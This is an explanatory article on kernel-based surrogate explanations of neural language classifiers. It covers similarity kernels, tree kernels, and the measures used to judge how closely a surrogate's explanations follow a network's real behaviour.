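# Kernel-based surrogate explanations of deep language models: how they work and how far they can be trusted

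## What a kernel surrogate is

A kernel surrogate is a simple model used in place of a neural network to examine what the network's decisions are based on. It scores a new input by comparing it with stored examples, usually texts from the network's training data, and taking a weighted sum of the similarities. The resulting explanation refers to particular sentences that a person can read.

Suppose an auditor has to judge a text classifier, a system that sorts texts into categories, and it labels the question "What is the capital of Zimbabwe?" as Location. The auditor can inspect every parameter, the numbers that training adjusts, but even BERT-base, a 2018 language model that is small by current standards, has about 110 million of them, and no single parameter stands for a word or a rule that anyone could check. Croce, Rossini and Basili (2019), in *Auditing Deep Learning processes through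 Kernel-based Explanatory Models*, attribute this difficulty to the high non-linearity of such networks, in which the effect of one parameter depends on many others. They propose supporting the decision with an analogy: the question belongs under Location because it resembles "What is the capital of California?", a training question with that label. An auditor with no background in machine learning can judge whether that comparison is a good one. The hard part is defining resemblance precisely enough to calculate it, and then showing that it is related to how the network reached its answer.

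### Similarity as a dot product

A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that measures the similarity of two inputs and equals the dot product of their feature vectors. A feature vector is a list of numbers describing an input, and the dot product multiplies two such lists entry by entry and adds the results. *Kernel Methods in Machine Learning* (Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola, 2008) gives the bag-of-words kernel as an example for text. Each word in the vocabulary has an entry in the vector, which is 1 if the word occurs in the text and 0 if it does not, so the dot product is the number of words two texts share. The questions about Zimbabwe and California have six words each and share five. Their kernel value is therefore 5, or 5/6 ≈ 0.83 after dividing by the product of the vectors' lengths so that identical texts score 1. This kernel ignores word order, so it treats "dog bites man" and "man bites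 dog" as identical.

A kernel can be computed without writing out the feature vectors. For example, squaring the bag-of-words count gives another valid kernel, whose features are all ordered pairs of words. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 100 million such features, but the computer only has to square one number, such as 5 to get 25. This larger space is called an implicit feature space because the calculation never lists its coordinates. Some kernels correspond to spaces with infinitely many dimensions. An implicit space lets the similarity take account of very fine combinations of features, but the auditor may have no practical way to tell which combinations made two texts alike.

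Computing the kernel for every pair among n inputs fills a table with n rows and n columns, the Gram matrix. Three sentences need nine entries and 10,000 sentences need 100 million, so large datasets usually call for some approximation. The table also provides a test of whether a similarity score is a kernel at all. For any choice of numbers c₁, …, cₙ, the sum of cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs must not fall below zero. Some natural-looking scores fail. Suppose a score gives 1 for each text with itself, 1 for texts A and B, 1 for B and C, and 0 for A and C. With c = (1, −1, 1) the sum is 3 − 4 = −1, so no feature vectors could produce these values. (If A coincides with B, and B with C, then A has to coincide with C.)

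### From similarities to a decision

A kernel machine is a model whose output is a weighted sum of kernel values plus a constant:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + b

Here the xᵢ are the stored examples, αᵢ is the weight on example i, and b is the constant. The sign of f(x) decides between two categories. When there are more than two, each category has its own weights. Most methods fit the weights to data, but the simplest version described by Hofmann and colleagues needs no fitting. It takes the average similarity of x to the positive examples, subtracts the average similarity to the negative ones, and adds a constant that depends on how spread out the two groups are.

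This form is common because of the representer theorem, which goes back to Kimeldorf and Wahba in 1971. By this theorem, the function that best balances error on the training examples against a penalty on complexity, among all the functions a kernel can express, is always a weighted sum of kernel values at those examples. An extension, mentioned in *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Kernel Methods by Gradient Perturbations* (2018), covers the constant b. Fitting therefore reduces to finding n weights, even though the space of functions can have infinite dimension. The theorem applies to the fitted function and does not guarantee that a neural network trained in the ordinary way has this form, or that a sum over training examples will reproduce the network's outputs.

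The example below compares the Zimbabwe question with three training questions to show how the sum works as an explanation. A positive score means Location. The similarities are bag-of-words values rounded to one decimal, the weights are illustrative, and b = 0.

| Training question and label | Similarity | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What is the capital of California?" (Location) | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.96 |
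| "How tall is the Eiffel Tower?" (Number) | 0.3 | −0.9 | −0.27 |
| "In which country does the river Danube begin?" (Location) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The contributions add up to 0.74, so the answer is Location. Almost all of the support comes from the California question. Deleting its term from the sum, with the other two weights unchanged, would give −0.22 and flip the answer. Removing the question from the training data and refitting the model would probably change the other two weights as well.

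Each contribution is an attribution, a score for how much one example added to the output, and it depends on both the example's similarity to the input and its weight. A close example with a tiny weight can matter less than a distant one with a large weight, so the most influential training example need not be the most similar. The constant b belongs to no single example. *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks* (Engel, Wang and colleagues, 2023) divides it equally among all the training examples so that the attributions still sum to the exact score. With b = 0.3, each of the three questions above would gain 0.1 and the total would be 1.04.

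### Another meaning of "kernel"

Two of the best-known explanation methods, LIME and KernelSHAP, use the word "kernel" in a different sense. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), explains a single prediction by fitting a small linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. For a text, these are typically copies with some words missing. A weighting kernel gives copies closer to the original more weight in the fit. KernelSHAP also fits a weighted regression, as Vidal and Ferry explain in their survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026). It does so to estimate Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the input's features by averaging what each one adds to every possible subset of the others.

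In both methods, the finished explanation consists of one number per word and contains neither a kernel nor any training sentences. The weighting kernel is used only during the fit, but its shape affects the resulting numbers. *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier* (2019) argues that LIME's weights concentrate too heavily around the original input. The two roles of a kernel can be confused because one formula can fill both. The Gaussian function, which falls off with the squared distance between two points, can measure similarity inside a kernel machine or weight altered copies of the input.

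### Where the network comes in

Researchers have used kernel models to study neural networks in quite different ways, and what an auditor can conclude depends on which way is used.

A developer can build the network on a kernel from the start. Croce and colleagues did this with the Kernel-based Deep Architecture (KDA), whose input is a list of kernel values that measure the similarity between a text and a set of training examples called landmarks. Because the network receives only these similarities, tracing a decision back to the input leads to actual training sentences. The explanation uses no second model, so strictly speaking there is no surrogate. However, the method cannot explain a classifier that was already trained another way.

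A kernel surrogate is a kernel machine that copies a trained neural network. Engel and colleagues built surrogates for several image classifiers and a BERT-base text classifier. Their main kernels are derived from the network itself and approximate the empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK), which treats two inputs as similar when small changes to the parameters would change the network's outputs on both in similar ways. Ideally, the surrogate would give the same probabilities as the network on every possible input, and each of the network's confidence values would then break down exactly into weighted similarities to training examples. Engel and colleagues use this ideal as a guide, but they test the weaker condition that the surrogate and the network rank inputs in a similar order.

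Kernel models can also predict how a network's output would change if someone removed part of what went into it. Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, describe a training run by a string of 0s and 1s, one digit for each training task, where 1 means that the run included the task. Their kernel compares two such strings:

k(s, s′) = exp(−γ‖s − s′‖²)

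The squared distance between two strings of 0s and 1s is the number of tasks on which the runs differ, and γ sets how quickly similarity fades as that number grows. The stored examples are subsets of tasks, each with the performance it produced, and the weighted sum predicts performance for a subset that nobody has tried. A kernel model can express the case where two tasks help only in combination, which a linear model with one fixed coefficient per task cannot. Measuring performance on many subsets would normally require retraining the model for each one, which Zhang and colleagues avoid with an approximation based on gradients. They checked its accuracy on models ranging from small multilayer perceptrons (basic networks with a few layers) to language models with 34 billion parameters.

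### What the fit rewards

Vidal and Ferry write the general problem of finding a surrogate g for a model h as

minimise L(g, h) + λR(g) over all candidate surrogates g

where L measures how far the surrogate's outputs are from the model's, R measures how complicated the surrogate is, and λ sets how much mismatch one will accept for a simpler surrogate. The choice of L also settles how far the explanation reaches. A local surrogate such as LIME's only has to match the network near one input, because the weighting kernel discounts everything else. A global surrogate has to match it across the whole range of inputs. Global does not mean that the explanation is the same for every text: a kernel machine that copies a whole classifier still gives each text its own list of contributions, because the similarities change with the text.

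The complexity term deserves a closer look, since "simple" has more than one meaning. For a linear model, LIME can count the weights that are not zero, which relates directly to how much a person has to read. Zhang and colleagues use kernel ridge regression, where L is the squared error and R is the squared norm of the function, roughly a measure of how sharply it varies between similar inputs. The weights then have a closed form,

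α = (K + λI)⁻¹y

with K the Gram matrix, I the identity matrix and y the list of observed outputs. Nothing in this formula pushes weights to exactly zero. A function can be very smooth and still draw on every stored example, so a kernel surrogate may count as simple in the mathematical sense and produce an explanation with 10,000 terms.

Engel and colleagues depart from the general recipe by fitting their surrogate's weights to the training labels instead of the network's outputs. The network affects the surrogate only through the kernel, so it is less certain how well the surrogate will agree with the network.

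### Fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility

Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the network's on stated inputs, which one can measure by running both models. Faithfulness is whether an explanation reflects what the network actually used to decide, and plausibility is whether it convinces a human reader. The last two definitions follow Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), who complain in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers often conflate the two. Other papers use the terms differently. Engel and colleagues use "faithfulness" for the agreement in ranking between their kernel machines and the network, which is fidelity as defined here, while Vidal and Ferry reserve "faithful" for surrogates that reproduce a model exactly over some region or over all inputs.

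High fidelity does not establish that a surrogate reasons like the original model. If one classifier of film reviews relies on the word "excellent", another relies on the phrase "five stars", and the two expressions always occur together in the test reviews, the classifiers will agree on every review. Each is then a perfect surrogate for the other on that data but gives the wrong reason for the other's decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg spell out the assumption needed to infer shared reasoning from shared outputs, which is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They also cite work by Wiegreffe and Pinter, who trained models to mimic another model's predictions while yielding different explanations. Low fidelity is more informative, at least as a warning, because a surrogate that reaches a different decision from the model cannot accurately explain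 the model's decision.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines a plausible explanation as one that is convincing, whether or not the model was right and whether or not the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions with them, even though the highlighted words had no connection with how the model worked. A gain in users' accuracy therefore shows that an explanation is useful, but not that it is faithful. The distinction matters most when someone relies on the reasons as well as the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the model's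 real reasoning.

Jacovi and Goldberg ask for faithfulness to be judged by degree, for particular models, tasks and kinds of input, rather than requiring explanations to be perfectly faithful. Any explanation shorter than the full computation leaves something out, so on some inputs it will diverge from what the model did, and a strict yes-or-no standard would reject nearly every explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also adopts this view, under which a method might be faithful enough for the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering.

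## Measuring how closely a surrogate follows a network

Researchers normally measure fidelity on texts that neither the network nor the surrogate saw in training. They can compare the two models' labels or their predicted probabilities. A surrogate can match all of the network's labels even when its probabilities are very different.

### Agreement on labels

The difference in test accuracy is the surrogate's share of correct labels minus the network's. Engel and colleagues report it for comparison with earlier work but consider it a flawed measure of fidelity because it ignores which texts each model got right. Suppose a network and a surrogate each sort ten texts into two categories and label eight correctly. The network gets texts 1 and 2 wrong, and the surrogate gets texts 3 and 4 wrong. The accuracy difference is 0, but the two models give opposite labels on four of the ten texts, so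 the surrogate cannot explain the network's decisions on those four.

Label agreement, the share of texts on which the models give the same label, is 60% in this example. It reveals the problem that the accuracy difference hid, but accurate models agree on most texts even when their mistakes are unrelated. If two binary classifiers are each right 95% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of texts. If a surrogate and a network are both that accurate, 90% agreement is therefore weak evidence that the surrogate follows the network.

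The misclassification coincidence rate covers only the mistakes. Engel and colleagues define it as

R_miss = (texts that both models assign to the same wrong class) / (texts that at least one model gets wrong)

In the ten-text example the rate is 0/4 = 0. For the two independent classifiers it is 0.0025/0.0975, or about 0.03, even though they agree on 90.5% of texts. A rate near 1 is much harder to reach by chance than high agreement is. It can still overstate the connection, because where the test set has a wrong label, two good models will both give the right answer and be counted as sharing a mistake. The rate is also based on few texts when the models are accurate. A network that is right 95% of the time gets only about 50 texts wrong in a test set of 1,000.

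### Agreement on probabilities

Labels don't show how confident a model is. A text that the network assigns to Location with probability 0.51 counts the same as one it assigns with probability 0.99. Three other measures use the probabilities directly.

Kendall's τ compares how the two models rank the texts. For every pair of texts, the pair is concordant if both models put the two texts in the same order and discordant if they do not. With NC concordant and ND discordant pairs,

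τ = (NC − ND) / (NC + ND)

which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 on four texts, and surrogate A gives it 0.8, 0.6, 0.65 and 0.1. Four texts form six pairs. The models order five of them alike and differ only on the second and third texts, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

R², the coefficient of determination, depends on the size of the gaps between the surrogate's outputs and the network's. It is 1 minus the ratio of the sum of squared gaps to the sum of squared distances of the network's outputs from their mean. For surrogate A this gives 1 − 0.0325/0.26 ≈ 0.88. The Pearson correlation measures how close the paired outputs lie to a straight line, and for surrogate A it is 0.97.

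A hypothetical surrogate B halves each of the network's probabilities. With two classes, a model's prediction is correct when it assigns the correct class a probability above 0.5.

| Measure | Surrogate A (0.8, 0.6, 0.65, 0.1) | Surrogate B (0.45, 0.35, 0.3, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | 0 | −75 points |
| Label agreement | 100% | 25% |
| R_miss | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| R² | 0.88 | −0.63 |
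| Pearson correlation | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Surrogate B labels every text wrongly but has a τ of 1. Engel and colleagues accept this because a τ of 1 means that some increasing function converts the surrogate's probabilities into the network's. For surrogate B, that function is doubling. Without the conversion, a surrogate's decisions can differ greatly from the network's. In one experiment, they trained an image classifier on pictures, a tenth of which had a yellow square and a false label. On test pictures with the square, one surrogate's accuracy was 81 points below the network's, with a τ of 0.45. Another surrogate's accuracy was within 0.2 points of the network's, but its τ was only 0.13.

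They argue against the Pearson correlation with a thought experiment. Two unrelated classifiers are both nearly always right on inputs split evenly between two classes. Each outputs a number close to 1 for one class and close to 0 for the other, plus a little random noise. Plotting one model's outputs against the other's gives two tight clumps, which a straight line fits very well, so the Pearson correlation is close to 1 for any two accurate models of this kind. Kendall's τ is only about 0.5. Half of all pairs contain one input from each class, and both models order these alike. In the other half, the order depends on the noise, so concordant and discordant pairs cancel out. When Engel and colleagues replaced the second classifier with a noisy copy of the first, τ rose to 0.75, while the Pearson correlation stayed near 1.

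A τ of 0.5 can therefore mean only that both models are accurate. But the baseline depends on which output one compares. The thought experiment uses the probability of one fixed class, whereas Engel and colleagues score their surrogates on the probability of the correct class, which is near 1 for almost every input if the model is accurate. Two models with independent errors and independent noise would then have a τ of about 0. Real models tend to be unsure about the same difficult texts, which would raise τ. An auditor could get a realistic baseline by training a second network from a different random start and computing its τ with the first. A surrogate whose τ is no higher than this baseline has captured nothing specific to the network it copies.

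Engel and colleagues acknowledge that τ uses a single value per input, while a classifier with several classes outputs one value per class. Suppose the network gives Location, Number and Person the probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, and the surrogate gives them 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. If Location is correct, the value that enters τ is 0.4 for both models, but the network predicts Number and the surrogate predicts Person. Engel and colleagues report R_miss alongside τ to catch such cases. They concede that the second measure makes it harder to say which kernel is best, and on BERT-base the two measures rank the kernels in nearly opposite orders.

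### High fidelity without the network's gains

A developer usually chooses a neural network over a simpler model because it predicts better. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, examined whether a surrogate with high fidelity also reproduces that advantage. He used linear surrogates, which predict a number by multiplying each input feature by a fixed coefficient and adding the results to a constant. His linearity score is the R² between a network f and the linear model g that best imitates it:

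λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x))

The numerator is the average squared difference between the two models' outputs, and the denominator is the variance of the network's outputs. A score near 1 means the linear model reproduces almost all of the variation in the network's predictions, whether or not those predictions are correct.

Eshbaugh tested small networks, with one or two hidden layers, on three regression problems, none involving text. The first was an artificial curve, y = x·sin(x) plus noise, used as a check. The network fitted the curve well, with an R² of 0.98 against the true values. No straight line could follow the curve, and λ was −0.01, as it should be.

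The second problem was to predict medical insurance costs. An ordinary linear model fitted to the real costs reached an R² of 0.78, and the network reached 0.87. The linear surrogate had high fidelity to the network, with λ = 0.92, but its R² against the real costs was only 0.67, lower than the ordinary linear model's. The surrogate was fitted to the network's output, including its errors, instead of the real costs. Both models were linear, so the restriction to straight lines cannot explain the gap between them.

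For the third problem, California house prices, Eshbaugh trained the models on the middle 80% of the income range and also tested them on the top and bottom 10%. Fidelity was about 0.65 in both the middle and top ranges, although the network's typical error rose from 0.519 in the middle range to 0.927 in the top range. Because of that rise, the surrogate's error went from 0.199 above the network's to 0.086 below it.

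These results do not show that fidelity is a bad measure of agreement with a network, because a surrogate meant to explain a network should copy its errors. The insurance result matters to an auditor because the 8% of variation that the surrogate missed may include the patterns that made the network worth using. A kernel surrogate can follow curved relationships that a linear one cannot, so it may not lose the same amount. But for any surrogate, a single average over all inputs does not show which part of the network's behaviour is missing.

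### Equal outputs with different reasons

Two models can agree perfectly and still reach their answers in different ways, as the film-review classifiers that relied on "excellent" and "five stars" showed. Engel and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their own surrogates reach answers the same way the network does. Researchers can now deliberately produce language models that agree in their answers but reach them differently.

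Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, made pairs of models that give the same answer for different reasons. They used knowledge editing, which changes a particular fact in a language model by adding the new fact to the prompt or adjusting the parameters. They edited one model to treat Berlin as the capital of France and another to treat London as the capital, so both should answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital. In another task, a model counts how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The correct answer is two, and a model edited to treat countertops as fruit and grapes as furniture should also answer two.

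On these questions, the paired models would score as identical on every measure of output agreement. Their outputs differ only on other inputs, such as a question about Berlin. Checking whether two models share a reason therefore requires finding or creating inputs on which different reasons would lead to different outputs. For the film reviews, that could be a review that contains "excellent" but doesn't mention five stars.

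### Deleting the evidence

A deletion test removes the words that an explanation names as evidence for a decision, then runs the network on the altered text. If the explanation is accurate, the network's confidence in that decision should fall. The result depends on the network and not just on the surrogate.

DeYoung and colleagues introduced two widely used versions in 2020. Comprehensiveness is how much the predicted class's probability falls after removing the words the explanation names, and a large fall is better. Sufficiency is how much it falls after keeping only those words, and a small fall is better. Suppose a network labels "What is the capital of Zimbabwe?" as Location with probability 0.95, and the explanation names the word "capital". If the probability is 0.60 without that word and 0.85 with that word alone, comprehensiveness is 0.35 and sufficiency is 0.10. Comprehensiveness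 is negative when removing the words makes the network more confident in its prediction, which *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) treats as a sign that the explanation may not be faithful.

A third test, infidelity, uses the sizes of the attributions as well as their order. If "capital" has an attribution of 0.3 and "Zimbabwe" 0.1, deleting both should lower the output by 0.4. If the output falls by 0.5, the squared error is 0.01. Infidelity is the average squared error over many alterations, so lower values are better.

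These tests can contradict one another. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that any two of the three can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. A simple case shows why. Suppose a network starts a film review at 0.5, adds 0.3 if the review contains "excellent" or "five stars" or both, and adds 0.1 for "recommend". A review with all three expressions scores 0.9. Compare an explanation that names only "excellent" with one that names only "recommend":

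| Explanation | Score without the named word | Comprehensiveness | Score with the named word alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "excellent" | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| "recommend" | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

"Excellent" scores higher on sufficiency and "recommend" scores higher on comprehensiveness, because deleting "excellent" leaves "five stars", which supports the same prediction. Neither result is a measurement error. Shanklin and colleagues argue that each test checks a different claim about the model, and that anyone choosing a test must justify the choice by the setting in which people will use the explanation. An auditor who wants to know whether the stated evidence was enough for the decision needs sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is better suited to checking whether the decision depended on that evidence, although it understates any evidence that has a substitute elsewhere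 in the text.

A kernel surrogate's explanation usually consists of training sentences rather than words. To test it, researchers remove those sentences from the training data and retrain the network, which takes far more computation than deleting a word. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is based on experiments of this kind.

### Whether the tests work on language models

Deleting words leaves fragments such as "What is the of?", which are unlike anything in ordinary training text. The network's confidence may therefore fall because the input is strange rather than because the evidence is gone. Softer versions of the tests try to avoid this by randomly keeping or dropping each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model. The probability of keeping an embedding equals the word's attribution.

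Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, identify a bias in this procedure. Suppose two methods rank four words identically, but one gives them scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 and the other gives them 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. In the soft sufficiency test, the first method keeps three words on average and the second keeps one. The first will probably do better simply because the model has more of the text. Huang and Chan correct for this by raising each method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same number of words on average.

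They compared attribution methods in this way on Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and ran a further test on a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Their new method did well on the corrected comprehensiveness test, but no method was consistently best on sufficiency. They also measured how the model's probabilities changed for every possible next word, not just for one answer. One could compare a surrogate with a classifier using the same distance over all the classes, which would avoid τ's restriction to one number per text.

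*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects to all deletion tests on large language models. Such a model may still predict a review's sentiment after every word that expresses sentiment is removed, by relying on what it learned in training. Comprehensiveness would then be close to zero even if the explanation correctly named the words the model used on the full text. The objection is sound for comprehensiveness, which measures whether the model needed the words. It matters less if an auditor wants to know whether the decision depended on the text at all, since an unchanged prediction is direct evidence that it did not.

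The tests need checking against cases where the right answer is known. Zaman and Srivastava's edited models provide such cases, because an explanation that mentions Berlin is faithful to one model and unfaithful to the other. For seven tests of explanations that language models write in sentences, they counted how often each test gave the faithful explanation the higher score. Guessing would do so half the time, a score of 0.50. No test did significantly better than guessing on all four tasks with both Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The most reliable test, which rewords the model's written reasoning and checks whether the answer stays the same, scored above 0.50 in all eight comparisons, but the margin was statistically significant in only five. On the fact-checking task, a test that replaces the reasoning with dots scored 0.82 with Qwen and 0.28 with Gemma. In further trials on Qwen models with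 up to 72 billion parameters, the tests did not consistently improve with model size.

A test succeeds on a pair only if it scores the faithful explanation strictly higher, so a test with only two possible verdicts fails whenever both explanations get the same one. This is probably much of the reason one such test scored 0.000 on every task. When Zaman and Srivastava replaced the dots test's yes-or-no verdict with a graded score, its result on the fact-checking task rose from 0.008 to 0.82. There is also some doubt about the known answers, because the edited models in the analogy task assigned the higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation in fewer than half of the pairs. This suggests that many edits had not worked.

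None of the seven tests evaluated surrogates or word attributions, so the results do not transfer directly to them. Chan and colleagues had earlier checked tests for attributions, using random scores as the unfaithful explanations. Detecting random scores is easier than telling apart two sensible explanations of the same answer, as an auditor comparing two surrogates must do.

### Fidelity in different groups of inputs

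An average over a test set can hide a group of texts on which the surrogate fails. If a surrogate agrees with a network on 95% of 900 texts in standard English and 55% of 100 texts in a regional dialect, the overall agreement is still 91%. A real case occurs in Eshbaugh's housing data, where the linearity score was about 0.65 in the middle and top income ranges but 0.289 in the bottom one.

Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, looked for such gaps in explanations of text classifiers. They applied six attribution methods, including LIME and SHAP, to five language models, the largest of which was RoBERTa-large with about 355 million parameters. Most of their test sentences came in pairs that differed only in gendered words, such as "he" and "she". They scored the explanations for complexity, stability and faithfulness, measuring faithfulness with hard and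 soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Of 5,040 combinations of dataset, model, method, measure and random seed, 72.4% showed a statistically significant difference between the genders, and 54.8% showed a significant difference of at least a fifth of a standard deviation. Differences remained common when they trained models from scratch on a gender-balanced dataset, so biased training data cannot be the only cause.

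The choice of test affected the result here too. On a dataset of stereotypes, the ordinary comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests showed significant differences between groups in 71.5% of runs, while the soft versions did so in fewer than 20%. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how the models react to missing words rather than the explanations. The differences were also most frequent when the task was to identify the gender in a sentence, where the gendered words are the evidence. Even so, an auditor cannot rule out such differences from the overall average alone.

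More capable models may reduce the problem in explanations written as prose. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) found 19 gaps in faithfulness between social groups, but none for the two most faithful models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1. Particular values in the data caused the smaller models to make errors, and those values were more common in some groups than in others. For example, the faithfulness of Ministral 14B's explanations was 75% for one group of students and 56% for another that differed in health.

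The same mechanism could affect a kernel surrogate if the kind of text it handles badly is more common in one group, so auditors need to measure fidelity separately for each relevant group. Small groups make this difficult. If a surrogate agrees with the network on 90% of 50 texts, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points, and a gap between two such groups would have to be even larger to be distinguishable from chance.

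## Networks built on grammatical similarity between sentences

Measuring fidelity is necessary only when one model is used to explain another. The KDA needs no surrogate, because its explanations use the same landmarks with which it compares each text. How much an auditor can learn from these explanations depends on what the similarities measure. Croce and colleagues compute the similarities with tree kernels, which compare the grammar of two sentences as well as their words.

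### Counting shared fragments

A parse tree shows how the words of a sentence group into phrases. The tree for "dogs bark" has a sentence node S at the top, a noun node N and a verb node V below it, and the words "dogs" below N and "bark" below V. Every node and its children follow a grammar rule. Here the rules are S → N V, N → dogs and V → bark.

Collins and Duffy, in *Convolution Kernels for Natural Language*, measure the similarity of two trees by the fragments they share. A fragment is a connected piece of a tree that has at least two nodes and contains only whole rules. For example, the phrase "the apple" follows the rule NP → D N (a noun phrase consists of a determiner and a noun), so a piece that joins NP to D alone is not a fragment. A tree's feature vector has one entry for every possible fragment, giving the number of times it occurs in the tree.

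The number of fragments grows exponentially with the size of the tree, so listing them is out of the question for a long sentence. Collins and Duffy instead take every pair of nodes, n₁ from one tree and n₂ from the other, and add up the fragments that start at both:

k(T₁, T₂) = Σ Δ(n₁, n₂)

The value of Δ depends on the grammar rules at the two nodes:

- If the rules differ, Δ = 0.
- If the rules are the same and the nodes stand directly above words, Δ = λ.
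- If the rules are the same and the nodes are higher up, Δ = λ × Πⱼ (1 + Δ(child j of n₁, child j of n₂)).

The product counts all the ways to extend a shared fragment downwards. At each child, the fragment can stop, which accounts for the 1, or continue with any fragment that the corresponding children in the two trees share. The decay factor λ lies between 0 and 1 and is applied once for each grammar rule in a fragment, so a fragment of three rules has weight λ³. When λ = 1, every fragment has weight 1.

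For "dogs bark" and "dogs sleep" with λ = 0.4, the noun nodes have the same rule, N → dogs, so Δ = 0.4. The verb nodes have different rules, so Δ = 0. For the sentence nodes, Δ = 0.4 × (1 + 0.4) × (1 + 0) = 0.56. All other pairs give 0, so the kernel value is 0.4 + 0.56 = 0.96. With λ = 1, the kernel value is 3, which is the number of shared fragments: "dogs" under its noun node, the bare rule S → N V, and the two joined together.

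Larger trees contain more fragments, so Collins and Duffy normalise the score by dividing it by √(k(T₁, T₁) k(T₂, T₂)). Each of the two sentences scores 1.584 against itself, so the normalised similarity is 0.96/1.584 ≈ 0.61.

This kernel can separate "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", which the bag-of-words kernel could not. If both sentences follow the rules S → N VP and VP → V N, each has 17 fragments, and they share 8. Their normalised similarity is 0.47 with λ = 1. It rises to 0.80 with λ = 0.4, because this setting removes most of the weight from the larger fragments, where the differences in word order mainly appear.

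Accepting that loss makes sense because lowering λ is one way to spread a kernel machine's weight over more training sentences. In Collins and Duffy's experiments, two different trees typically scored around 100, while a tree scored vastly more against itself. A kernel machine built on such values gives nearly all its weight to the most similar training sentence and behaves like a nearest-neighbour rule. The calculation is also fast, since most pairs of nodes have different rules and contribute nothing. Running time was close to linear in the size of the trees.

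### Matching words by meaning

Exact matching is a strict test when training data are scarce. "The apple" and "the red apple" follow different rules, NP → D N and NP → D A N, so their noun-phrase nodes add nothing to the Collins–Duffy score. Moschitti introduced the partial tree kernel in 2006, which also counts incomplete rules. It can match the determiner and noun in both phrases and skip the adjective, lowering the score for the gap. *On the Readability of Kernel-based Deep Learning Models in Semantic Role Labeling* (Rossini, Croce and Basili, 2019) states that partial matching usually leads to higher accuracy.

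The partial kernel still gives no credit for two different words with related meanings. The smoothed partial tree kernel, from Croce, Moschitti and Basili (2011), in *Structured lexical similarity via convolution kernels on dependency trees*, does so by means of word vectors, lists of numbers learned from a large body of text in which words with similar uses have similar vectors. For two words,

Δ = μλσ(n₁, n₂)

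and for two nodes higher up,

Δ = μσ(n₁, n₂) × [λ² + Σ λ^(d₁+d₂) Π Δ(matched children)]

The sum runs over every way of choosing the same number of children from each node, in order and possibly with gaps. The numbers of positions the two choices span are d₁ and d₂. For words, σ is the cosine similarity of their vectors multiplied by a constant. For grammatical nodes, σ is 1 if the labels are the same and 0 otherwise. The factor λ discounts choices of children that are long or have gaps, and μ discounts deeper structures.

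Suppose "capital" and "population" have a cosine similarity of 0.5, the constant is 1, and λ = μ = 0.4. The two words contribute 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.08, half as much as identical words would. The noun nodes above them contribute 0.4 × (0.16 + 0.16 × 0.08) ≈ 0.069, compared with 0.074 for identical words. The shared grammar therefore contributes almost as much as it would if the words matched. In question classification, the smoothed kernels cut the error of the previous best method by 41%.

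Annesi, Croce and Basili (2014), in *Semantic compositionality in tree kernels*, then compared combinations of words. Their compositionally smoothed partial tree kernel labels a grammatical node with a head word and its modifier. In "What instrument does Hendrix play?", the node above "instrument" is labelled with the pair "play" and "instrument", which indicates a musical instrument rather than a surgical one. The version used in the KDA represents a pair by the vector Ah + Bm, where h and m are the vectors of the head and modifier, and A and B determine how each contributes.

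This can make two phrases more similar than their head nouns. If "capital" and "population" still have a similarity of 0.5, "Ethiopia" and "Nigeria" have a similarity of 0.8, and each head noun has a similarity of 0.3 with each country, then simply adding the vectors gives "capital of Ethiopia" and "population of Nigeria" a similarity of 0.73.

Questions with high kernel similarity can belong to different categories. In Croce and colleagues' question data, "What is the capital of Ethiopia?" and "What is the population of Nigeria?" have a kernel similarity of 0.98, where the bag-of-words kernel would give 4/6 ≈ 0.67. But the first asks for a location and the second for a number. "What was FDR's dog's name?" and "What was J.F.K.'s wife's name?" also belong to different categories, with a kernel similarity of 0.97.

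These scores are not errors in the kernel. Croce, Rossini and Basili (2018) point out in *On the Readability of Deep Learning Models* that the kernel's values do not depend on the task. If the task were to sort questions by continent, a near-perfect match between the questions about Ethiopia and Nigeria would be correct.

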